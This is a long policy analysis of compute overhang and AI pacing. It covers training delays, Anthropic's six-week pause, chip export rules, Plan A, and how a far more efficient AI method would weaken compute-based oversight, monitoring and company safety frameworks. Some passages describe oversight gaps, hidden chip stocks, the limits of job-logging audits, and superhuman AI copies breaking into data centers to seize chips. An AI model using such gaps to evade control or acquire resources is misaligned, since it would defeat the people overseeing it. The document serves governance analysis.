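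The same arithmetic applies to slower construction. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, so American developers could give up a large share of theirs and lose less ground than many people expect. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, halving a developer's compute sets it back about five months. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. Halving American compute might erase most of the current lead, but Chinese developers would also have less American work to follow.

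### Altman's argument for hurrying

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew the opposite conclusion in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), arguing that if AGI came sooner, takeoff would probably be slower because there would be less of a compute overhang. Sandberg reasoned similarly in 2010 that an early AI would have to wait for new hardware.

The argument works only if chips accumulate at much the same rate whatever happens in AI. That was roughly true when most buyers of graphics chips were gamers, but Altman's later plans are hard to reconcile with it. In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand chip production. A year later, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-center program. Critics replied that someone who feared an overhang wouldn't try to build one. Altman could answer that OpenAI uses its chips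 as soon as it gets them, so none pile up. That answer doesn't help in the case considered here, because a more efficient kind of AI could take over chips that are already in use.

A broader reply is that AI progress drives chip production. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* describes this happening in early 2026. Weekly token usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, quadrupled between January and March. Anthropic began limiting access to its tools at busy times, and in April it announced a $100 billion partnership with Amazon to secure up to five gigawatts of capacity.

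If a race to build data centers led to the discovery at the end of 2029, a rough calculation suggests it would leave a smaller overhang than slower building only if the slower path took at least four years longer to reach the discovery. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year from about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, companies will have bought around 850 million by the end of 2029. If they instead kept spending at the 2026 level, and a dollar bought twice as much computing every two and a half years, they would reach that total around the end of 2033. The required delay would be shorter if the boom slowed on its own.

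Critics also object that the argument lets a side effect outweigh the main effect, which is that slowing down directly gives people more time to prepare. An overhang might cancel that benefit under some proposals, but anyone who thinks so should show it with numbers for a specific proposal.

Building fewer data centers could bring forward the discovery of a more efficient method, a drawback that Altman's argument leaves out. A company that lacks the chips to keep scaling up language models has more reason to look for a method that needs fewer. But slower construction would also leave researchers with less compute for experiments and for AI agents that might help them, which could delay the discovery. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

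### Four ways to slow down

Proposals to slow AI down include some that would make the overhang larger:

| Policy | Hardware available to a new method | Date of the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Building fewer data centers | Less | Earlier or later |
| Training less on existing hardware | The same, or more if construction continues | Perhaps a little later |
| Delaying research on new methods | More, unless construction also slows | Later |
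| Reserving hardware for approved uses | Less, while the rules hold | Perhaps a little later |

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on training limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They would not train models that predict better than the limit until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but prefer other measures, partly because developers could game this one. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could predict text badly and still be extremely capable. The limit would be even less useful against a successor that learned by trial and error, because such a system might predict text too badly to reach it, however capable the system became.

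Training less also leaves in place all the hardware on which copies could run. Some people worry that training takes a huge amount of compute while each copy needs only a small amount. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog doubts that small changes in this gap should affect decisions, because the cost of running the AI matters more. This seems right for a successor too, since its copies would run on hardware that companies had built for something else.

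Delaying research on new methods could postpone the discovery itself. Byrnes thinks progress toward AGI depends on researchers who experiment with small models and publish what they find, so limits on large data centers would hardly affect it. But if construction continues at its present rate, each year of delay would multiply the hardware available when the method arrives by about 2.5. Delaying research is much safer if construction slows as well.

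The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has suggested several rules that American regulators could impose. One would make companies wait, perhaps nine months after training a model, before using it for AI research. This could delay a successor if language models were going to find it, but would do little to slow a small group of people working with ordinary tools.

Another of the group's proposals, in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), would require companies to devote, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research. Outside auditors with access to the companies would check the shares. That would leave 5 percent for everything else, whereas OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development in 2025. The compute available for training a successor would therefore fall about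 tenfold, far more than slower construction could achieve in two years, and the data centers would stay open for other work.

The rule would limit copies much less, because a company could sell access to the new AI and run it on the 70 percent set aside for customers. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so that they had little to gain by using it to make AI more capable. The weakness is that if researchers found a much better method while using that hardware, they might have to publish it too.

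### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he wanted time to improve security and alignment, and will extend the delay if progress isn't good enough by January. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei made the announcement in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he says he still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable.

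Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to projects such as alignment. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable.

Most other work continued, including research, and customers kept access to the models Anthropic had released on November 9. None of the announced steps concerned construction. In October, builders had started work on a 720-megawatt site for Anthropic in West Virginia, according to Cleanview.

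The AI Futures Project estimated that the pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

| Measure | Median delay to dangerous capabilities | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all office work |
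|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks late | 2–3 days | – | – |
| 14-day waiting period, throughout takeoff | – | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period, from January 2027 | – | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Anthropic has adopted only the 14-day rule, and Amodei wants a law that would impose the longer period on all leading developers. A waiting period probably gains more time than delaying a training run, because it repeatedly keeps the best model out of capabilities research. That research continues while a training run is delayed, so the run can use better methods when it starts.

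Outsiders can't easily check even the six-week pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. The company had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus in October. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway.

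### Does a training delay store up a jump?

While a company waits to train, builders keep adding hardware. At present growth rates, the world's stock grows by about 11 percent in six weeks, so Anthropic's six-week delay adds very little to the overhang. Over a one-year delay the stock would grow to 2.5 times its current size, and over three years to about 16 times. If somebody then found a much more efficient method, developers could use it on all of that hardware at once. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and restart later in a worse position, and prefers rules that let governments adjust the speed.

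Construction might slow during a long delay, though. Invesco's *Are we slowing down AI progress?* names better models and wider use as the two main sources of demand for AI computing. If developers slowed their work on better models, the first source would weaken, and investors would have less reason to pay for data centers. Invesco expects any such effect to be short-lived, because existing models will become cheaper and more people will use them. Wider use could therefore keep the stock of computing hardware growing even if training stopped.

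According to Semafor's *View*, the AI Futures Project's own plan for a treaty, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would have the United States and China pause frontier research for a couple of years, while deliberately adding data centers to spread the benefits of existing AI. Tom Davidson worries that the accumulated chips would be "dry tinder", according to *introduction for and reactions to plan a*. For some protection, the plan proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", a form of deterrence that threatens data centers. Rodriguez and Cox report that countries would also trade allowances for compute, to hold its growth to one doubling a year.

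Ten years of growth at that rate would still multiply the stock by about 1,000. One defender of the plan replies that there have been few radical improvements that work with far less compute than the leading systems use. The defender adds that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success, and that the treaty wouldn't necessarily lead them to search harder. The record of past AI advances supports this reply for any single year, but it is less reassuring over a decade, because with 1,000 times the stock, even a tenfold efficiency gain would make it possible to run an enormous number of copies.

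### What a slump would do

Investors could slow construction without any policy. In the fall of 2026, after a rush of fundraising in August and September, smaller cloud companies found it harder to raise money. Mint's *2 things that could hit the brakes on the AI boom* reports that bonds CoreWeave had issued in September were trading at 67 cents on the dollar, and that an Australian rival had withdrawn its share offering. Demand for chips was still strong. Builders started 28 percent less data-center capacity in the third quarter than in the second, but October was the second-biggest month on record.

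If demand did fall, owners would try to rent out what they couldn't use. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in May 2026 that the company could sell computing as a cloud service if it had overbuilt, according to Hindustan Times' *Will Someone Finally Blink in the AI Spending War?*. A small group with a promising method could then get machines immediately and cheaply. If rental prices fell by three quarters, the few million dollars that now pay for a thousand H100s for two months would pay for four thousand over the same period. Owners with idle machines would also be more willing to lend them for work on an unproven approach than they are during a shortage.

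Researchers might be more likely to discover a more efficient kind of AI if demand fell because language models had disappointed their users. Researchers and investors would then have more reason to try something else, although they would probably have less money for it.

Newcomers might not keep this advantage for long. The large cloud companies have other income and could buy chips and data centers from rivals that run out of money. Mint suggests that scarce capital and local opposition could work like arms control among the cloud companies, letting each spend less without falling behind the others.

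Some of the hardware might never run. The Week's *Data centers* reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may get built in the near term, and a warning that companies could end up with more chips than their data centers can hold. Uninstalled chips would contribute little to a sudden jump in AI capabilities, though owners could install them faster than factories could make new ones.

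If construction stopped for several years, the stock of chips would shrink as some failed, but it would become obsolete more slowly than during a boom. Chips drop out of frontier training after about four years mainly because better ones replace them. If few new chips reached the market, the old ones would remain the best available for longer, so hardware from the boom could still support a jump in AI capability years after companies stopped adding to it.

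## Could governments still control AI through chips?

Governments could also regulate who uses the chips and for what, without limiting construction. This approach, called hardware governance, relies on chips being much easier to find than ideas. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out that only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. Most chips end up in giant data centers, where governments can count them, and few groups can afford enough to train a leading language model.

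After a large efficiency gain, the data centers would be as visible as before, but a developer would need far fewer chips, and nobody can track every small group of chips.

### The rules in late 2026

Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test it for dangers and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Congress has not passed a national equivalent. Representative Lori Trahan published a revised outline for one, the FRONTIER Act, on November 19, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff,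 2026).

Export controls limit which countries can buy the best chips. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy toward China by replacing a presumption against licensing certain chips with a case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Congress has since moved toward tighter controls. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to put the AI Overwatch Act into the annual defense bill. The act would bar sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. Congress still has to pass the bill.

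The same package is set to include the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a mechanism that tracks their location or monitors inventory. The version introduced in 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose location checks, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called the tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia now says it will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can show government auditors where its chips are.

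A rule that BIS (2026) announced in November covers remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the limit is

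12,000,000 / (2,000 × 8) = 750 H100s.

Data centers have to find out who owns their customers. An operator can need a new license for chips already in a foreign data center if it starts using them for a restricted customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that American companies receiving chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil must report every month. Malaysia also plans to make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

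The 750-chip limit depends on who the customer is, so it wouldn't apply to an American group with a new method. The same rule removed a control on exporting some models' weights, though BIS had never enforced that control. Weights would be the easiest part of a new AI to smuggle.

### How an efficiency gain weakens the rules

A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²³ after a thousandfold gain in efficiency. The table shows the same calculation for a system as capable as Grok 4, assuming the chips run at 30 percent of peak speed and the developer is willing to wait 100 days.

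| g | Training compute | H100s needed | Above California's 10²⁶? | Above Europe's 10²⁵? | Above 750 H100s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 100 | No | No | No |
| 100,000 | 5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1 | No | No | No |

Lawmakers could lower the threshold to 10²³ FLOP, but it would then cover even GPT-3, which is weak by today's standards. If they left it at 10²⁶ FLOP, it would permit much stronger systems than they intended. After a thousandfold gain in efficiency, a developer who stopped just short of the threshold would have effective compute of almost 10²⁹ FLOP, about 20 times as much as the largest training runs of late 2026.

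The 750-chip limit is restrictive today because 750 H100s would need about 35 years to repeat Grok 4's training. If training became a thousand times more efficient, the same chips could do it in about 13 days.

Location checks would have to be almost perfect to catch a hundred H100s, which are probably one 400,000th of the number running today. Smugglers already move far more than that. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. At around $30,000 per chip, $1 billion buys more than 30,000 chips.

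Export controls would work better if their purpose is to keep China behind the United States, because the United States would still have about seven times as much computing power if both countries had the new method. But the controls couldn't keep dangerous AI out of China. By the end of 2025, Chinese buyers had computing power equal to about 2 million H100 chips. After a thousandfold gain in efficiency, this could do the work of 2 billion H100s running today's methods.

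### Could limits on compute prevent the discovery?

A government might try to stop researchers from finding the method by limiting the compute they can use for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how well such limits would have worked in the past. It lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute for all the experiments in the original paper and noted the speed of the hardware.

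About half of the innovations would still have been possible if each project had been limited to either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight H100s. All the models trained for the transformer paper took only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, which one H100 could do in about a day. A quarter of the innovations needed hardly any compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be tested without training a whole model. However, some of these needed many chips for a short time.

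The study leaves out failed experiments and much of the large-scale testing that follows a first paper, so the real projects used more compute than it counts. But researchers under a cap would waste less and, like companies short of chips, might put more effort into methods that need little compute. Caps could work better in future, because the compute used per innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue to 2028, the median project, excluding innovations that need hardly any calculation, will use about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s.

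Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume a much closer link between compute and ideas. In their model, from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in one also slows the other. This may describe language-model research as a whole fairly well, but it is less convincing for a single discovery by people who work with small models.

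Byrnes expects the successor to come from such people, and thinks a ban on experimenting with toy models and publishing the results is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He expects that once the method is known and developed, tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. He thinks it would be "only marginally helpful" for governments to know where all the giant data centers are and what code they run.

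His number is believable if the method needs as little compute as he claims, since renting ten H100s for 12 days costs roughly $10,000. At the low value of g, his number is much too high, because a developer would need 10,000 H100s for 100 days, and probably no more than a few hundred organizations could arrange that.

### Control over running the system

Running millions of copies of the new AI would still require large data centers, and a government could control those even after it had lost track of training. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* argues more generally that if the most severe risks come from the most capable models and their large-scale use, overseeing the biggest users of compute can address those risks "at least for a time". At Carlsmith's best guess for the compute needed to match the brain, and at realistic chip speeds, a million copies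 would need around 5 million H100s, an eighth of the hardware now running. A customer with 750 H100s could run only about 150 copies.

Governments could still control AI through chips as long as inference takes a lot of compute and the AI is dangerous only in large numbers. At the high value of g, 750 H100s could run 15,000 copies. Even 150 copies of a superhuman AI might be enough to design a weapon, or to break into other people's data centers and take any more chips they needed. Training works best on closely linked chips, but separate copies could run on machines rented from hundreds of companies under different names, and the November rule counts sites together only if they are linked.

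Inspectors would also have trouble telling the new AI from a language model, because a data center looks much the same running either one. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job, including its chip hours, model and user, and publish a summary. They concede that their basic method wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but think extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. Six percent of the hardware OpenAI used at the end of 2025 is about 100,000 H100s. In 100 days, those chips could repeat Grok 4's training once with today's methods, or a thousand times if training became a thousand times more efficient.

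### How long would a lead last?

Oversight of the leading companies protects people only until others have the same AI. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough idea of how long that takes. In July 2026, Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* put the open-weight Kimi K3 at about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June. In early December, Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and writer, calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in computer security was six to seven months.

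A more efficient successor to today's AI could spread faster, because rivals would need much less hardware to copy it. But it could spread more slowly if its discoverer kept the method secret and sold no access, because open-weight developers catch up partly by studying published methods and training on other models' answers. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would lag by 13 to 14 months without access to American work, which suggests how much time secrecy might gain.

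The lead would therefore probably last between three months and a little over a year. Governments would have to use rules they already had, since even the Chip Security Act's original deadline for location checks was six months after passage.

### Rules that don't count FLOP

A threshold could depend on what an AI can do, so that it applies to any method, however little compute it used. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the government specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and act once a developer crosses that line. European law already partly takes this approach, since the European Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. But someone has to test an AI before regulators can apply such a threshold, and regulators can't test a system they don't know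 about.

Company size is easier to measure. A rule for all developers with more than $500 million in revenue would cover a successor discovered at OpenAI. California's law wouldn't cover the new model unless its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft federal bill from June 2026 that would require leading developers to hire licensed auditors to judge whether their precautions against catastrophe were adequate. Auditors with access to a company's research might notice a new method that didn't show up in a FLOP count. A small company with the same method would escape both kinds of rule.

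Lawmakers could also lower a compute threshold each year to keep up with better algorithms. Lowering it threefold a year would roughly match past progress in language models but would be far too slow for a sudden jump in efficiency.

Limits on research and publishing could delay the discovery of a more efficient method or slow its spread. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from MIRI, would cap the size of training runs and track chips. It would also ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Research on a method that needed only a hundred chips would fall under the ban on both counts. But officials would have to recognize dangerous research early, when an important method may still look unremarkable in small tests.

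An agreement to shut down large sites in an emergency would work against any kind of AI that ran there. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, puts about 99 percent of the relevant compute in large data centers that countries could declare. Under the plan, each side would hold switches that could disable the other's new data centers. Countries could also build data centers on third-country soil, where a rival could destroy the machines without starting a world war.

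By the earlier estimate, halving the stock of hardware would make a decisive difference about 7.5 percent of the time. On the same assumptions, shutting down 99 percent of it would do so

log₁₀(100) / 4 = 50%

of the time, for as long as the shutdown lasted. None of the other measures comes close. But a shutdown would also cut off everyone who uses language models, so governments would hesitate to order one, and a delay of a few weeks could make it useless. About 400,000 H100-equivalents would also keep running elsewhere, which is plenty at the high value of g.

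### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* combines several of these measures in one international deal, called Plan A. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move nearly all of them to sites both countries can inspect. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop, according to Astral Codex Ten.

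According to the plan, the two countries could trace an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips, and if one of them hid the remaining 1.5 percent, its secret project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. A much more efficient AI method could shorten that considerably. If 40 million H100-equivalents are running, 1.5 percent is 600,000, and after a thousandfold efficiency gain these could do as much as 600 million can today. The inspected sites could use the same method and would still have 65 times as much hardware, which should discourage a government that only wants to win a race from hiding chips. This advantage would help less if the secret project built an AI that nobody could control.

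Plan A would also make all AI research public, so that each country could see what the other was doing. People working on a secret project could then read about a new method as soon as everyone else did. The plan is meant to limit this danger by relying more on added compute than on better algorithms, but that wouldn't help if somebody discovered such a method anyway.

Astral Codex Ten supports the plan but acknowledges that such deals become impossible once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. The post predicts that steady improvements in chips and algorithms will eventually make such training possible, and it calls for the deal to achieve its aims within a decade or two. A sudden efficiency gain could make the deal unworkable in its first year.

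The United States and China might never agree to such a treaty. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington would be least willing to give China the things that would attract it, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up. Inspections could be another obstacle. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. More inspections would have given more assurance, but also more opportunities for spying. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. An AI treaty could easily have a similar gap, with inspectors in the giant data centers but no limits on small groups of chips.

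## How much warning would there be, and what can be prepared?

Warning time is the time between the first recognizable sign of a dangerous system and the system's arrival. It depends on who is watching, because a result that alarms a specialist may mean nothing to a legislator. Officials can't track every small group of chips, so if a new method needs only a few chips, the first warning will have to come from what the method can do.

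### Five stages of warning

| Stage | What it would reveal | Who would probably know |
|---|---|---|
| First small-scale result | The method learns a narrow task from unusually little data or calculation | Its inventors, and readers of their paper if they publish |
| Recognition by specialists | Other groups can reproduce the result, and it improves with size | Researchers in the same field, then the leading AI companies |
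| Public demonstration | The system does something language models can't | Customers, journalists and governments |
| Large training run | How far the method scales | The developer, its cloud provider and any auditors |
| Widespread use | The effects on jobs, security and politics | Everyone |

The transformer went through these stages slowly, which gave specialists about three years' more notice than the general public.

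A successor might skip some stages. At the high value of g, a single H100 could train it in 100 days, so there would be no large training run for a cloud provider to notice. A company that already owned the chips might complete its largest training run before showing the public anything.

### Why a successor might stay out of sight

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that the new kind of AI will be less impressive than today's language models until two years or less before it becomes superintelligent. He also thinks developers will probably never release an earlier version. They would need little money for compute, so they would feel little pressure to earn revenue. Instead of spending a month preparing the current version for customers, an engineer could spend it making the AI much better. Developers might also hold it back out of caution, or because they were still studying it. Byrnes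 doubts they would use it much even internally, though he allows that an early version might earn money in robotics.

The argument about money depends on g. At about $3.50 an hour for each H100, a 100-day run would cost around $84 million at the low value of g and $840,000 at the middle value. Flourish, a startup that studies real neurons in the hope of building AI that needs only as much power as a laptop, has raised $500 million, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026). Leaving salaries aside, that would pay for six runs at the low value and about 600 at the middle value. At the low value, Flourish would soon have to show investors something to raise more money, while at the middle value it could work quietly for years if its investors were patient.

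### The signs a gradualist expects

People who expect gradual progress think weaker versions of a more efficient AI method will reveal it early. They would look for commercial products, unusual results at small scale, changes in hiring, and sudden purchases or reassignments of compute.

Companies already sell or promote alternatives to today's designs. Unconventional AI released a series of oscillator-based models in June (Deutscher, 2026, *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series*). In *What Comes After Transformers?*, Lorica (2026) interviews the head of Pathway, which is working on models that learn from experience. It is hard to know which of these efforts matters. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports a system that costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's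 capacity for split-second motor control* reports a 10,000-fold cut in calculations, but a huge saving on a narrow problem such as motor control is weak evidence of a general method.

Suppose specialists see 50 striking efficiency claims a year, and a real successor appears once in ten years, or once in 500 claims. If a quick check passes 90 percent of real successors and 2 percent of other claims, it will pass about 11 false alarms for every real successor it passes, or roughly one false alarm a year. A small team could easily investigate that many, but no government would shut down data centers just because a claim had passed the quick check.

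A better check is to train the new system at several sizes and measure how fast its error falls as training compute, C, increases. If the avoidable error falls as C^(−0.20), a hundredfold increase in compute leaves 40 percent of it. If it falls as C^(−0.15), as with language models, 50 percent remains. Researchers could detect this difference with runs too small to be dangerous. The slope matters more than the starting level, since the transformer's advantage was modest in small experiments and grew with scale. A system that learns by trial and error would need a different measure, such as its score after a given amount of practice.

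Changes in hiring and compute use would be later and weaker signs. A company would probably move its best researchers or buy many chips only after it was fairly sure the method worked. Even at the low value of g, a training run would use 10,000 H100s, or 0.025 percent of the hardware now running, so hardly anyone except the supplier would notice. If a leading developer redirected most of its research compute, more people would notice, at least among the employees whose experiments were stopped.

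A group's reputation for safety could mislead observers. Byrnes says that almost everyone he can think of who is trying to replace language models describes their work with words like "controllability" or "robustness". He thinks most of them are sincere, but a regulator who relied on these descriptions might ignore the projects he considers most dangerous.

### What today's tests would miss

Benchmarks measure what a system can do on the day of the test. Someone who has never studied chemistry will fail a chemistry exam today but might pass after a year of study, and a fast-learning AI might need only a week. Byrnes similarly argues that a system that keeps learning may not understand something during a test but may work it out later.

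OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, partly because people keep finding better ways to use a model. People have to find those improvements for a language model with fixed weights, but a system that kept learning could gain new abilities after a test without anyone's help. Its developer could keep the results valid by freezing a copy after testing, but that copy would lose the ability to learn, which made the system valuable. Frequent retesting would let the system keep learning, but if it could learn a profession in a week, it could learn 13 between quarterly tests.

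Testers could measure learning speed directly by giving a system an unfamiliar subject and a limited amount of practice, then recording how its score rises with experience and compute. The subject would have to be invented, because earlier knowledge makes an enormous difference, as it did for the people who played the disguised video game. If each new version needed much less practice than the last, that would be a warning even if final scores were still low. The leading companies' frameworks set capability thresholds for what a system can do, but have no separate threshold for how fast it learns.

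Forecasts have a similar weakness, because most extend trends in language models' training compute or test scores, and a different learning algorithm might not follow those trends. Byrnes points to a 2020 study in which LSTMs and transformers had different curves relating compute to performance. He guesses that AGI will probably arrive between 2030 and 2050. If the probability is spread evenly over that period, it is about 5 percent a year. That is high enough to justify preparing, but the estimate is too broad to plan around a particular year.

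### Raising compute in steps

A developer could avoid one giant leap by raising compute in fixed steps and testing the system after each. Anthropic once had a rule of this kind. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the 2024 version required a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of improvements made once the main training had ended. A thousandfold efficiency gain would contain

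ln(1,000) / ln(4) ≈ 5

such steps. If the rule had counted only physical compute, the new system might not have needed any test, because its training could use less hardware than the previous model's.

Greenblatt guesses that a fourfold increase in compute would improve the AI by about 0.7 standard deviations of human ability. At that rate, it would take four or five such increases to go from the level of the best humans to strongly superhuman. Testers would therefore have several chances to see how quickly its abilities were growing.

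This assumes that results at one step help predict the next. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold safety buffer, so that tests would detect a danger well before further scaling produced it. In 2024, Anthropic found that its tests in one area hadn't been built to establish this buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the risk minimal while capabilities rose fairly smoothly with scale. That reassurance would be weakest in the first runs of a new method, when nobody had experience of how it scaled.

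OpenAI's original testing rule would have suited a more efficient kind of AI better than its current rules do. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. The testing rules in the 2025 version include neither trigger. Anthropic now publishes a general risk report every three to six months, with extra reports for models that pose significantly greater risks.

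### Would company safety frameworks apply?

Suppose a team at a large company trains a prototype on 100 H100s. It learns new subjects faster than a person but has learned very little so far, and only the team uses it.

Anthropic's thresholds depend on capability and risk, so the small amount of compute wouldn't exempt the prototype, but it might not cross any of them. A model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly due in large part to automated research. In Anthropic's example, effective compute that normally grows 9-fold a year would have to grow 81-fold. A thousandfold gain would easily exceed that, but it wouldn't count if human researchers had found the method by themselves. An obscure prototype also wouldn't meet another threshold,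 which is for AI that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive assets.

OpenAI's framework comes closer to covering this case. It applies to agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the capability frontier, and OpenAI can also choose to test a model during development. If a system becomes a superhuman research scientist, OpenAI has to stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The same requirement applies if the AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. This second trigger would come too late if the whole transition took two months.

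OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the law, would be less useful. It covers models as California and European law define them, and those definitions depend on compute thresholds. At the middle value of g, training would use 5 × 10²³ FLOP, well below both thresholds. OpenAI notes that its *Preparedness Framework* doesn't depend on these thresholds.

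Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines the models it covers as "trained on a large data set". Read literally, this could exclude a system whose main advantage was that it needed little data. Google probably wouldn't rely on that technicality, but the timing of its safety measures is a more serious problem. Its main assessment of dangerous capabilities comes before a model's first external release, and Byrnes thinks that release may never happen. Google also monitors models during development, and tests more often if progress is so fast that its safety margin looks too small. But even if a model could automate AI research, Google would need to protect against misuse or misbehavior only before external release or high-risk internal use. Until then, it could keep developing the model without those protections, as long as the weights were secure enough.

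All three companies could miss the prototype if their staff think it is too weak to matter. Startups may have no safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with published policies, and Flourish, Pathway and AMI Labs are not among them.

### What companies could promise in advance

A company could close most of these gaps by agreeing to take precautions if it achieves a large efficiency gain. For example, it could promise to notify the government and begin stepwise testing if a system matched a leading model using a tenth of the compute, or learned unfamiliar subjects faster than people. The promise would require little of companies now because none is known to have such a system.

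A developer that keeps such a commitment could fall behind its competitors, though. Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026, explaining that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

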